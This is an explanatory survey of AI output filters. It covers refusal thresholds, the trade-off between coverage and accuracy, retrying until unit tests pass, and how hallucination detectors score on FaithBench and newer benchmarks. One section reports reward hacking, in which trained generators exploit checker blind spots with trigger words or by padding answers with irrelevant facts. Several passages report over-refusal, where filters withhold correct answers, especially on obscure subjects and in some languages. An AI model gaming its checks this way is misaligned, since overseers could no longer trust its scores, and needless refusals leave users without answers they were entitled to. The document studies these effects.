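Before the model writes an answer, HALT estimates whether the model is likely to answer correctly. This estimate is the same for every draft, so it can't be used to rank them. GopherCite's reward model instead assesses whether a particular answer fits a particular quotation. Early estimates are also less accurate. When Bhatnagar and colleagues gave their detector the answer as well, the chance that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one rose from 87% to 94% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. However, an early estimate lets the system send a doubtful question straight to a stronger model instead of refusing it.

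For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, they report accuracy on TriviaQA at four levels of coverage. The other columns are calculated from those figures, per 1,000 questions.

| Coverage | Accuracy | Wrong answers released | Correct answers withheld | Correct answers lost per error removed in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.7% | 143 | 0 | – |
| 80% | 91.6% | 67 | 124 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 95.6% | 26 | 283 | 3.9 |
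| 40% | 97.7% | 9 | 466 | 10.6 |

Each reduction in coverage removes fewer errors and more correct answers than the one before. At 40% coverage, the system withholds more than half of the model's correct answers.

These accuracy figures are hard to trust. The same paper lists the model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7% and doesn't explain the gap. The two figures can't describe the same questions, because 95.6% accuracy at 60% coverage requires 574 correct answers per 1,000, and a model with 56.7% accuracy has only 567. Results from Zhang and colleagues imply an accuracy of about 60% for this model and dataset. Perhaps the 85.7% is the share of questions that the detector classified correctly. The table is still a fair illustration of the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, but it is weak evidence about HALT.

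### Counting false rejections

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They had three small open models answer every question, withheld the answers with the lowest scores, and checked how many of those were wrong. The table shows the result for Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA when it withholds 273 of 1,000 answers. The counts are calculated from their published percentages, and the first row shows the expected result of withholding answers at random.

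| Score used to refuse | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 109 | 164 | 60% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 119 | 154 | 62% |
| Model's own judgement that the answer is true | 206 | 67 | 74% |
| Semantic entropy | 237 | 36 | 78% |

All four rows have the same coverage, but filtering by the best score withholds less than a quarter as many correct answers as filtering by word probabilities. Semantic entropy takes far more computation because it measures how much ten further answers to the same question disagree in meaning. The true number of correct answers withheld is probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because a language model marked the answers, and in a check of 300 it marked as wrong 25 that humans had accepted.

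TruthRL instead trains the generator itself to refuse, rewarding it with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Averaged over three models and three datasets, 84% of its refusals were on questions that the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. TruthRL made fewer errors for the same share of questions answered, but mainly because the training had improved its answers.

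Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and used an external detector, which reads activations, to withhold answers. At matched coverage, the error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, a small gain, and TruthRL still did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. The larger benefit is control, since an operator can move a threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining usually shifted its coverage by less than five points. In 2022, Menick and colleagues had likewise trained GopherCite always to answer and used the threshold to decide when to decline.

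False rejections are harder to count when the model itself decides to refuse, because there is no withheld answer to check. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) let a model refuse questions, then repeated the refused ones with an instruction to answer them all. A correct answer on the second pass showed that the refusal was a false rejection. They used both passes to estimate how closely a model's chance of refusing tracks its chance of being wrong. Prompts that called for more caution made models refuse far more often, but on average barely changed how closely refusals tracked errors.

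### Who gets refused

A filter that works well should refuse more questions about rare subjects, because language models know less about them. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, Qwen-2.5-7B gets only about a fifth of the questions right. After TruthRL training, it answered 20% of PopQA questions and 73% of TriviaQA questions. People who ask about obscure subjects would therefore get far fewer answers.

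The released answers were also worse on PopQA, where 29% were wrong, compared with 16% on TriviaQA. With an equal mix of the two kinds of question, the average error rate would be 19%, which is too low for PopQA and too high for TriviaQA.

False rejections also varied by dataset. With semantic entropy set to the same coverage as TruthRL, 92% of the answers withheld on PopQA were wrong, but the model had few correct answers there and the filter withheld a third of them. On TriviaQA, it withheld 6% of the correct answers. Each dataset had its own threshold, so a single shared threshold would give different figures. Even so, a filter can withhold almost only wrong answers and still suppress a large share of a model's correct answers on a subject.

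Inputs that a model often gets wrong don't always receive low confidence scores. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that had learned a misleading shortcut, such as treating words like "not" as a sign of contradiction. Average accuracy rose with more refusals on all five of their datasets, but the groups for which the shortcut failed gained less accuracy or even lost some. On MultiNLI, a standard dataset for training entailment models, when the classifier answered only half the examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

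On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, a stricter threshold made the classifier refuse more but lowered its accuracy in the worst group, because it was most confident about the people it got wrong. Training the classifier to be similarly accurate on every group before adding refusals helped, but this requires knowing the groups during training.

Refusals can also cluster by language, which an overall rate can hide. In *HealMed*, a 2026 test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused only 16 times in 3,600 responses (0.44%), but 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, and the rate in Zulu was 2%. These were the model's own refusals, which may reflect its safety rules, and GPT-5.4 refused only about twice in total.

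### Supported but false

Some false answers pass a filter like GopherCite's because they come with good quotations. Menick and colleagues tried the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers both supported and plausible. Other raters compared the same answers with a list of trusted ones and judged only 22% truthful. So at least 37% of the answers had convincing evidence but were false.

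When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are real, and both answers are faithful to them in a narrow sense. The raters' comments suggest they noticed that the answers weren't literally true. Their instructions told them not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false. But Menick and colleagues had not prepared for slogans and fiction, where a quotation can seem to support a literally false answer well enough.

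Quoting evidence did not make the model more truthful. Gopher without quotations gave truthful answers 31% of the time, more than GopherCite, partly because it dodged more questions. If we count only answers that were both truthful and informative, the two were about even, at 21% and 22%.

A higher threshold would probably not remove these errors. The reward model learned to predict the raters' judgements, so an answer that looks supported to raters should score well. The threshold may even favour the false answer over the true one. Hardly anyone writes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the true answer is hard to support with a quotation. GopherCite did better on the question of how much of the brain people use, because articles debunking the 10% myth exist. Menick and colleagues give another example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which is easy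 to believe but impossible to prove with a short quotation. A filter that requires a quotation will tend to reject true statements of this kind.

Scores based on the model's own confidence also struggle with misconceptions, because a model may be confident in a myth that appeared many times in its training data. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B, its average word probability and its own check of its answer. When the model answered 80% of the questions, self-checking cut the error rate from 37% to 27% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only from 44% to 40% on TruthfulQA. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that HALT also can't detect errors that the model learned from false training data.

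## Unit tests as a filter: what happens when a system retries until it passes

A system whose answer fails the filter can keep writing new answers until one passes. This looks better than ranking or refusing, because the user always gets an answer that has passed the check. The method suits computer code, where software can run each program against unit tests, which check that particular inputs give the right outputs.

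Code is also useful for studying the effects of retrying. Unit tests are an incomplete check, but a fuller set of tests reveals which of the accepted programs were wrong. Finding the errors in accepted prose usually takes a person.

### Passing three tests and failing a hundred

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. It filtered programs with the original tests, then used the extended suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance. MBPP has about three original tests per task and 105 extended ones, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). The models ranged from weak open ones to GPT-4o, and each wrote at least 200 programs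 per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program written by the model CodeGen-6B also rounded each number down to a whole number. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

Programs that passed the unit tests were wrong more often when weaker models wrote them. In many cases, a weak model's passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by retrying, however much computing it uses.

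*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that HumanEval's tests accept 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o. Weak models still do worse after filtering because they are wrong so much more often, which is the prevalence effect again. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. With those acceptance rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's.

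The extended tests are also imperfect. Zhang inspected 2,821 false acceptances by a small model on MBPP and confirmed a real bug in only 48% of them, so many of the others may have been acceptable programs. Stroebl and colleagues removed the most suspicious tasks, including 28 where every accepted program from every model failed the extended tests, but their figures probably still overstate the number of real bugs.

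### The ceiling for one question

The limit on retrying follows from the catch rate $c$ and false-rejection rate $f$ in the first section, with $p$ now the chance that an attempt at one particular question is wrong. An attempt is right and accepted with probability $a = (1-p)(1-f)$, and wrong and accepted with probability $b = p(1-c)$. Otherwise the filter rejects it and the system tries again. If attempts are independent, the chance of releasing a right answer within $N$ attempts is

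$$a + a(1-a-b) + a(1-a-b)^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{a+b}\left(1 - (1-a-b)^N\right) .$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the ceiling is $a/(a+b)$, which is one minus the residual error rate for a single attempt. Retrying one question therefore raises the chance of getting an accepted answer towards 100%, but an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

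If the generator is right 90% of the time and the filter accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, retrying until an answer passes can raise accuracy to at most $0.9/0.91 = 98.9\%$. If the generator never gets the question right, accuracy stays at zero, and a filter that sometimes accepts wrong answers will eventually release one.

### Why the error rate rises anyway

Real workloads mix easy and hard questions, and the hard ones get most of the retries. Suppose the same filter as before checks answers to 100 questions. The generator answers each of 80 questions correctly 90% of the time and never answers the other 20 correctly.

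| Attempts allowed | Answers released | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 72.0 | 2.8 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 4.7 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 88.2 | 79.1 | 9.1 | 10.3% |
| 10 | 93.0 | 79.1 | 13.9 | 14.9% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 79.1 | 20.9 | 20.9% |

The second attempt is arguably worth it, since it adds 6.5 right answers and 1.9 wrong ones. After that, each further attempt gains almost nothing on the 80 easy questions, but gives wrong answers to the 20 impossible ones another chance to pass the filter. Compared with a single attempt, unlimited attempts add 7 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Releasing every first attempt without a filter would give 28 wrong answers, so unlimited retries remove most of the filter's benefit.

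Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. They used the values from the refusal rule in the previous section, with the penalty for a false acceptance set between 0 and 8. Even when they treated computing as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, shows why. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a right program, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures imply that, per 100 tasks, the first attempt produces 56 right and 11 wrong programs that pass the tests, the second adds 8 right and 6 wrong, and the third adds 3 right and 4 wrong. If a bug does as much harm as a right program does good, the system should stop after two attempts.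 If a bug does more than about five times as much harm, the system shouldn't try at all.

The Code Llama and Command models were exceptions to this finding. Their wrong programs built up much more slowly, and the best number of attempts was far higher, especially when the penalty for bugs was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

A run of rejections is evidence that the question is too hard, so a system should give up after a few. It can also use a stricter filter when more attempts are allowed. Iyengar tested this on AI agents repairing real software, with a language model as the filter and no credit for declining. With only one attempt, filtering at a fixed threshold lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected good repairs and the agent couldn't try again. The best plan found from pilot data used no filter when one attempt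 was allowed, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more.

### What carries over to prose

The ceiling and the effect of mixing easy and hard questions apply to any filter that sometimes accepts wrong answers, including a detector that checks a summary against an article. The specific numbers, such as "fewer than ten attempts" and the size of the gap between weak and strong models, come from short Python tasks with tests written by people and don't carry over to other settings.

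Prose filters also reject much correct text, whereas the study's tests were meant to accept every correct program. When a system retries, a false rejection mostly wastes computing time, because the system will probably generate another correct draft. It also slightly lowers the ceiling, because a wrong draft gets more chances to pass first. If the filter in the example rejected half of all correct answers, the ceiling on an easy question would fall from 98.9% to 97.8%.

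Text detectors also have an adjustable threshold, which unit tests lack. Iyengar tested 19 reward models as filters on answers that a large and a small Llama model gave to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. After he reset the thresholds separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did. An operator can adjust a text filter in the same way, but has to measure its acceptance rates again whenever the generator changes.

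A long answer is also harder to retry than a short program. A new draft may correct one claim but introduce an error in another, so a system that retries until every claim is accepted will take longer on longer answers. GopherCite avoids open-ended retrying by choosing from a fixed number of drafts, but its accuracy still depends on how reliable its highest scores are.

### Shared blind spots

The example assumes that the filter has the same 10% chance of accepting any wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts every wrong answer to 2 of the 20 impossible questions and rejects every wrong answer to the other 18. The average rate on those questions is still 10%, but unlimited retries now release wrong answers to only 2 of them, so concentrated errors do less damage than scattered ones when a system retries. However, they can make adding a second filter much less effective. Two such filters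 that err independently would together accept 1% of wrong answers, but if the second accepts the same wrong answers as the first, those to both questions still get through.

A filter works worst when it misses the same mistakes the generator tends to make. This is a risk when both are language models trained on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where chance would give 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers were used as the answer key, this overstated the accuracy of most weaker models, because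 they often shared its mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the measurements closest to faithfulness checking. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, which is the task of an entailment model. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the majority view of 100 annotators served as the correct answer and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

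Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of leading models, including these three, and those of small open models was only 0.07. But the small open models were right only about two-thirds of the time, which limits their use as filters for leading models. A mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

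Adding judges helps only on some tasks. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, and taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one made no useful difference. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions about Colombian law right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

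None of these studies directly measures a faithfulness filter against its own generator. A detector that reads a source doesn't rely only on what it remembers, so gaps in knowledge that it shares with the generator should matter less. Shared misreadings of the source could still matter, as Kohli's results suggest.

### Training the generator on the detector's score

Retrying until an answer passes selects from answers the generator could already write. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, using a detector's scores to make high-scoring answers more likely. If some kind of wrong answer scores well, the generator can learn to write it more often, and the catch rate measured before training no longer applies.

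Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with imperfect checkers and concluded that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. False acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or destroy its ability. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. In another experiment, a language-model judge tended to accept text that merely looked like the start of an argument, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But the trigger has to work reliably. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the model didn't learn the "python" trick when it worked only half the time.

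Models can exploit factuality scores in a less obvious way. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

| What training rewarded | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
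|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, plus detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In the first three rows, the higher the model scored on facts, the lower GPT-4o rated its answers. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Even a perfect detector would have rewarded these facts, because they were true and the reward didn't measure whether they answered the question.

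Adding a reward for relevance fixed most of this with little loss of accuracy. In the fourth row, a language model compares each of the trained model's answers with the original model's, and the reward includes a bonus when the trained model's answer is better. The size of the factual gain is less certain, because no people checked the answers and VeriScore also produced the final measurements, although with different underlying models. This reuse is a milder form of the problem with DataTuner, which was used to grade its own results.

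*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward instead. An answer earns 1 if a language model finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Under a percentage score, an answer with one false claim among fifty safe ones would still get 98%, so padding can raise the score. Under the all-or-nothing reward, padding only adds chances to fail. Training this way cut the share of false claims in long answers by 39%, from 61.9%, with nearly as many correct claims as before. The score on AlpacaEval, an automated test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for training on a percentage score. Some of that stability may come from two other safeguards, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a rule that stopped training if any general ability fell by more than 10%.

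Some researchers think the danger is overstated. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) randomly reversed test results while training a model to write code. With up to 20% of results reversed, average performance stayed within one percentage point of normal training, though given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be nearly three points. The errors changed at random each time, so the experiment provides little evidence about tests that consistently miss the same faults. When a small language model replaced the tests as the checker, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704.

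Zhang's experiment is a better test of lasting blind spots, and its results are also fairly reassuring. He trained one set of models on the original MBPP tests and another on the extended ones. The incomplete original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points. The models were rewarded for bugs they already tended to write, but didn't learn to write more of them. They were small and trained for only 400 steps, so a stronger model with more training might still learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

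Another safeguard is to keep part of the detector fixed so that training the generator can't change it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B with a detector that reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can change its words, but it can't fool the detector by changing its own activations. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the model making fewer errors by itself, and the rest came from corrections made while the system was running.

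The detector can also keep learning. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a generator that earns rewards for writing false claims the detector catches only some of the time. Those claims then become training data for the detector. The generator could still get a high reward without writing convincing errors, so the method needs extra rules about which claims qualify.

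## FaithBench and its successors: how accurate hallucination detectors are

A fuller set of tests can expose incorrect programs that pass unit tests, but for prose, researchers have to compare a detector's outputs with human labels. They use these comparisons to calculate a text filter's catch rate and false-rejection rate. The same detector can look good on one kind of text and nearly useless on another.

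### Four kinds of detector

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is Vectara's detector from the first section and a descendant of the entailment models that Falke and colleagues tried. It reads the source and the generated text together and gives the whole generated text one score between 0 and 1. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has 110 million parameters and runs on an ordinary computer. MiniCheck, from 2024, is a similar classifier that can check one claim at a time against the source. Its developers trained it on examples written by a large language model, and its largest version has 7 billion parameters.

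A prompted judge is a general language model that reads an instruction, the source and the text, then writes a verdict, sometimes with reasons or a list of unsupported passages. It needs no special training, but it is slow. In December 2025 vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, estimated that using GPT-4 this way takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents per request.

A token-level tagger such as LettuceDetect reads the source, the question and the answer, and outputs a score for each token of the answer. Software then joins neighbouring flagged tokens into passages. This suits filters that delete or rewrite errors, which must first locate them.

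A probe reads a model's activations, as HALT does, and outputs a score, often just a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. Most probes need the generator's own activations, which companies with closed models don't share. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead has a second model read the finished answer and uses that model's activations.

### How FaithBench chose and labelled its summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), first released in October 2024, is probably the best-known hard test for these detectors. It draws on Vectara's public leaderboard, for which dozens of language models had summarised the same short passages. Some passages are designed to mislead the models by mixing facts about two people in the same profession. The researchers took summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran five detectors on them: HHEM-2.1-Open, two classifiers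 from Google, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed garbled passages, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, then marked the suspicious passages in each summary. At least two people read every summary. They chose between three labels:

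- "Unwanted" means that the text contradicts the source, or that it is neither supported by the source nor true.
- "Benign" means that the text clearly goes beyond the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept it.
- "Questionable" means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

The "benign" label covers cases that Maynez and colleagues wanted to allow, like the "2016" London mayoral election. Each summary takes the worst label that anyone gave to any part of it. When scoring detectors, Bao and colleagues counted benign summaries as good and questionable ones as wrong, so 501 of the 750 summaries counted as wrong.

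### What a score near 50% means

Most detectors had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 60%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published balanced accuracy and F1 scores.

| Detector (2025 results) | Balanced accuracy | Wrong summaries caught | Good summaries falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% | 9% | 5% |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa version) | 55.2% | 70% | 60% |
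| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.2% | 16% | 4% |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.2% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-4o checking claim by claim (RAGAS) | 62.3% | 47% | 22% |

These detectors score near 50%, close to chance, but they fail in very different ways. HHEM passes almost everything, so as a filter on this text it would remove almost nothing. MiniCheck flags two thirds of all summaries, good and bad, so it would throw out most of the good ones.

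The scores are low largely because of how the summaries were selected. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, their average accuracy on it must be either 60% or 40%, depending on which side is right. A test made only of such splits would therefore keep the average for those five detectors between 40% and 60%, however accurate they are on other summaries. Detectors that weren't used in the selection also score lower, to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

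FaithBench leaves out most of the easy summaries that all five detectors would judge correctly, and ordinary traffic contains many of these. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o with one prompt on several tests. The model scored 62.5% on FaithBench, but 80.4% on summaries from older systems and 85.1% on summaries from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported passages in answers from six language models. The higher figures are a better guide to ordinary use, though the models used for RAGTruth date from 2023.

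The selection also leaves out most summaries that fooled all five detectors, because the detectors agreed on them. So although FaithBench is hard, it is a poor test of the shared blind spots described in the previous section.

### Moving the threshold

HHEM and MiniCheck may differ partly in how high a score they require to count a summary as correct. In an invented example, a detector scores ten summaries. The six correct ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the four wrong ones get 0.75, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10.

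| Flag everything below | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold classifies every summary correctly, because one wrong summary scores higher than three correct ones. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. It doesn't change how well the scores separate the two groups. The correct summary scores higher in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong summary, or 83%. This is the ranking measure from earlier sections, which is called AUROC in papers. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many errors will get through at a given threshold.

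A common way to set the threshold is to choose the value that maximises the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate on labelled examples. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, did this with 1,000 examples per task. In the invented example, this method gives a threshold of 0.8. But the method doesn't account for how common errors are. If only one summary in a hundred were wrong, a threshold that rejects half of the good ones would be a very poor choice.

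Reading the score as a probability is also risky. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges' confidence can be high even when their accuracy is close to chance.

### FaithJudge: showing the judge some answers

Debatable labels might explain detectors' low scores on FaithBench, so Tamber and colleagues dropped the summaries labeled benign or questionable and kept the 599 that most annotators had called clearly wrong or clearly fine. The best existing detector, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, still scored only 68.8% on these in 2025.

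The researchers' own method, FaithJudge, raised balanced accuracy to 84.0%. It gives the same o3-mini the nine other summaries of the article, along with the passages people had marked in them and the labels they chose. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 wrong summaries (81%) and falsely rejected 27 of 203 good ones (13%).

That is a big improvement, but the method requires people to label several summaries of each source first. This works for a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles, but a filter in a product usually gets a source with no labelled summaries. Even with FaithJudge's rates, if one summary in twenty were wrong, only about a quarter of the flagged summaries would be wrong.

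FaithJudge was unreliable on the summaries that Tamber and colleagues had dropped. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. A company that wants its filter to allow true additions can't rely on FaithJudge to identify them.

### Real conversations

People use language models for more than summarizing short passages. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a test built from 400 conversations that people had with 25 chatbots in 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two answers. Annotators judged 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) wrong, and the rate rose to 60% on mathematics and on dates.

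There is usually no source to check against here, so the judge has to rely on its built-in knowledge. Most of the errors (157) contradicted facts about the world. Another 85 didn't fit the request, such as a reply that described amphetamines to a user who had asked how to make them. A detector that only compares text with a source would have no basis for flagging that mismatch.

The best of six judges, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 63.9%, or 64.3% when it was also given the earlier part of the conversation. It caught 65% of the wrong answers, and its published precision implies that it rejected 17% of the good ones.

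This F1 isn't directly comparable with FaithBench's balanced accuracies. The same results give a balanced accuracy of about 74%, and flagging every answer would give an F1 of 48%. The human annotators averaged an F1 of only 73.8% when scored against each other, so a much higher score for the judge might not mean much. All six judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so these results probably underestimate what judges could do even in 2025.

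### Scores from December 2025 to October 2026

Small trained detectors can now match large general models on standard tests. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter detector that reads a source and a claim, and outputs a verdict with an explanation. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for about 52,000 existing training examples. They dropped an example if the verdict contradicted the existing label, if the explanation didn't help a small model reach the right label, or if the example didn't help with judging other kinds of text. They trained the detector on the remaining 28,000, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained small model to the correct verdict.

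On 12 datasets, FaithLens averaged 86.4% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 for correct claims and the F1 for wrong ones. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1%, which is too close to rank the two, but 1,200 checks cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Without careful data selection, FaithLens's average fell to 81.2%.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors on 6,461 texts from six tasks, including summarisation, translation and biography writing. A prompted model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, did best at finding the sentences that contain errors. It is small and no longer new, so the best current judges would probably score higher. About 38% of the texts come from summarisation and translation systems from 2020 or earlier, which makes the test less informative about current generators.

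The wording of the question given to a judge can greatly affect its accuracy. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Jev, a judge trained to output calibrated probabilities, had an AUROC on RAGTruth of 78.8% with a general question and 88.0% with a question written for faithfulness. In one error, a chatbot had mentioned a made-up report and then retracted it. Jev still flagged the final reply, apparently because the question's wording suggested that the earlier mention counted.

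| Published | Detector | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | FaithLens | 12 datasets | macro-F1 86.4% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 12 datasets | macro-F1 86.1% |
| December 2025 | MiniCheck | 12 datasets | macro-F1 80.7% |
| September 2026 | Jev | RAGTruth | AUROC 88.0% |
| October 2026 | Grounding probes | mainly one benchmark | AUROC 87.9–89.4% |
| October 2026 | GPT-5-mini | SHAM-Bench, by sentence | F1 69.1% |
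| October 2026 | LettuceDetect | SHAM-Bench, by sentence | F1 63.8% |
| October 2026 | MiniCheck | SHAM-Bench, by sentence | F1 63.2% |

MiniCheck's two scores differ by 17 points, but that doesn't mean it got worse. The tests contain different texts and use different measures.

### Long sources and long summaries

Some detectors never receive the relevant evidence because the source text is truncated. Faujdar and Kadvani gave an entailment model the first 800 characters of each source, but the articles in their summary test had a median length of 3,458 characters. The model's AUROC was 56.7%, barely above guessing. It rose to 62.9% with 1,600 characters but fell to 57.7% with 3,200, because the input was longer than the model was configured to handle.

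The best fix was to split the article into pieces and score the summary by averaging each sentence's best match, much as Falke and colleagues did. This scored 68.3% but took about twenty times the computation. The same model scored 79.5% on short answers, so truncated sources account for about half of the gap.

Errors can also be harder to detect in long texts. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found that HHEM caught 67.2% of wrong short answers but only 32.2% of wrong summaries. HHEM gives the whole summary one score, so a single false sentence barely lowers the score when the rest is accurate.

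Checking each claim separately can make a detector better or worse. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, it raised HHEM-2.1-Open's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%. But the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averaged 73.5% over four datasets when it checked whole summaries and 71.2% when it checked individual claims. Splitting a summary into claims gives a detector more chances to reject something by mistake, and a claim can lose its meaning outside its context.

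HoVer, one of the 12 datasets in the FaithLens study, consists of claims that can only be checked by combining facts from several places. MiniCheck scored 74.9% on HoVer and about 81% on the other eleven datasets, while FaithLens scored 82.9% and about 87%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly better on HoVer than on the others, so this weakness seems fixable with more computation per claim.

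### Disputed labels

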